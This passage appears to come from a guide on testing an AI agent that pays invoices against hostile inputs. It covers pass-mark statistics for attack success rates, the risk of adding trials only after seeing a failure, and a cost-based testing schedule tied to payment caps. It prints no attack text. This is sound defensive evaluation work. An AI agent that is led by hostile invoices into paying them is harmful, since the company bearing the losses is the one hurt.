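An acceptable agent will sometimes fail a test with a strict pass mark. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the bound the company accepted. The chance of at least one success in 600 trials is $1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%$. If the company tested this agent every month, it would needlessly suspend the agent about five times a year.

A larger test reduces the problem. Allowing at most one success in 950 trials supports the same 95% bound of 0.5%, and an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would fail it only about 25% of the time. The company has to choose this rule before testing starts. If it begins with 600 trials and adds another 350 only after seeing a success, an agent with a true rate above 0.5% gets two chances to pass.

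*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that stricter checks can also hold back beneficial updates, and suggests strict release rules for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. If an update repairs a security flaw, the old version stays exposed while the new one awaits testing.

How often to test should therefore depend on how much money the agent can lose. Suppose a full test costs €1,000 in staff time and computing, and would catch a rise in the attack success rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. With 20 hostile invoices a month and a payment cap of €500, that rise adds at most $20 \times 0.01 \times €500 = €100$ to the expected monthly loss. A monthly test would cost ten times that, so this company should test after changes and perhaps twice a year, and rely on its payment limits in between. With a cap of €50,000, the same rise could add as much as €10,000 a month, and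 a monthly test would be cheap by comparison.
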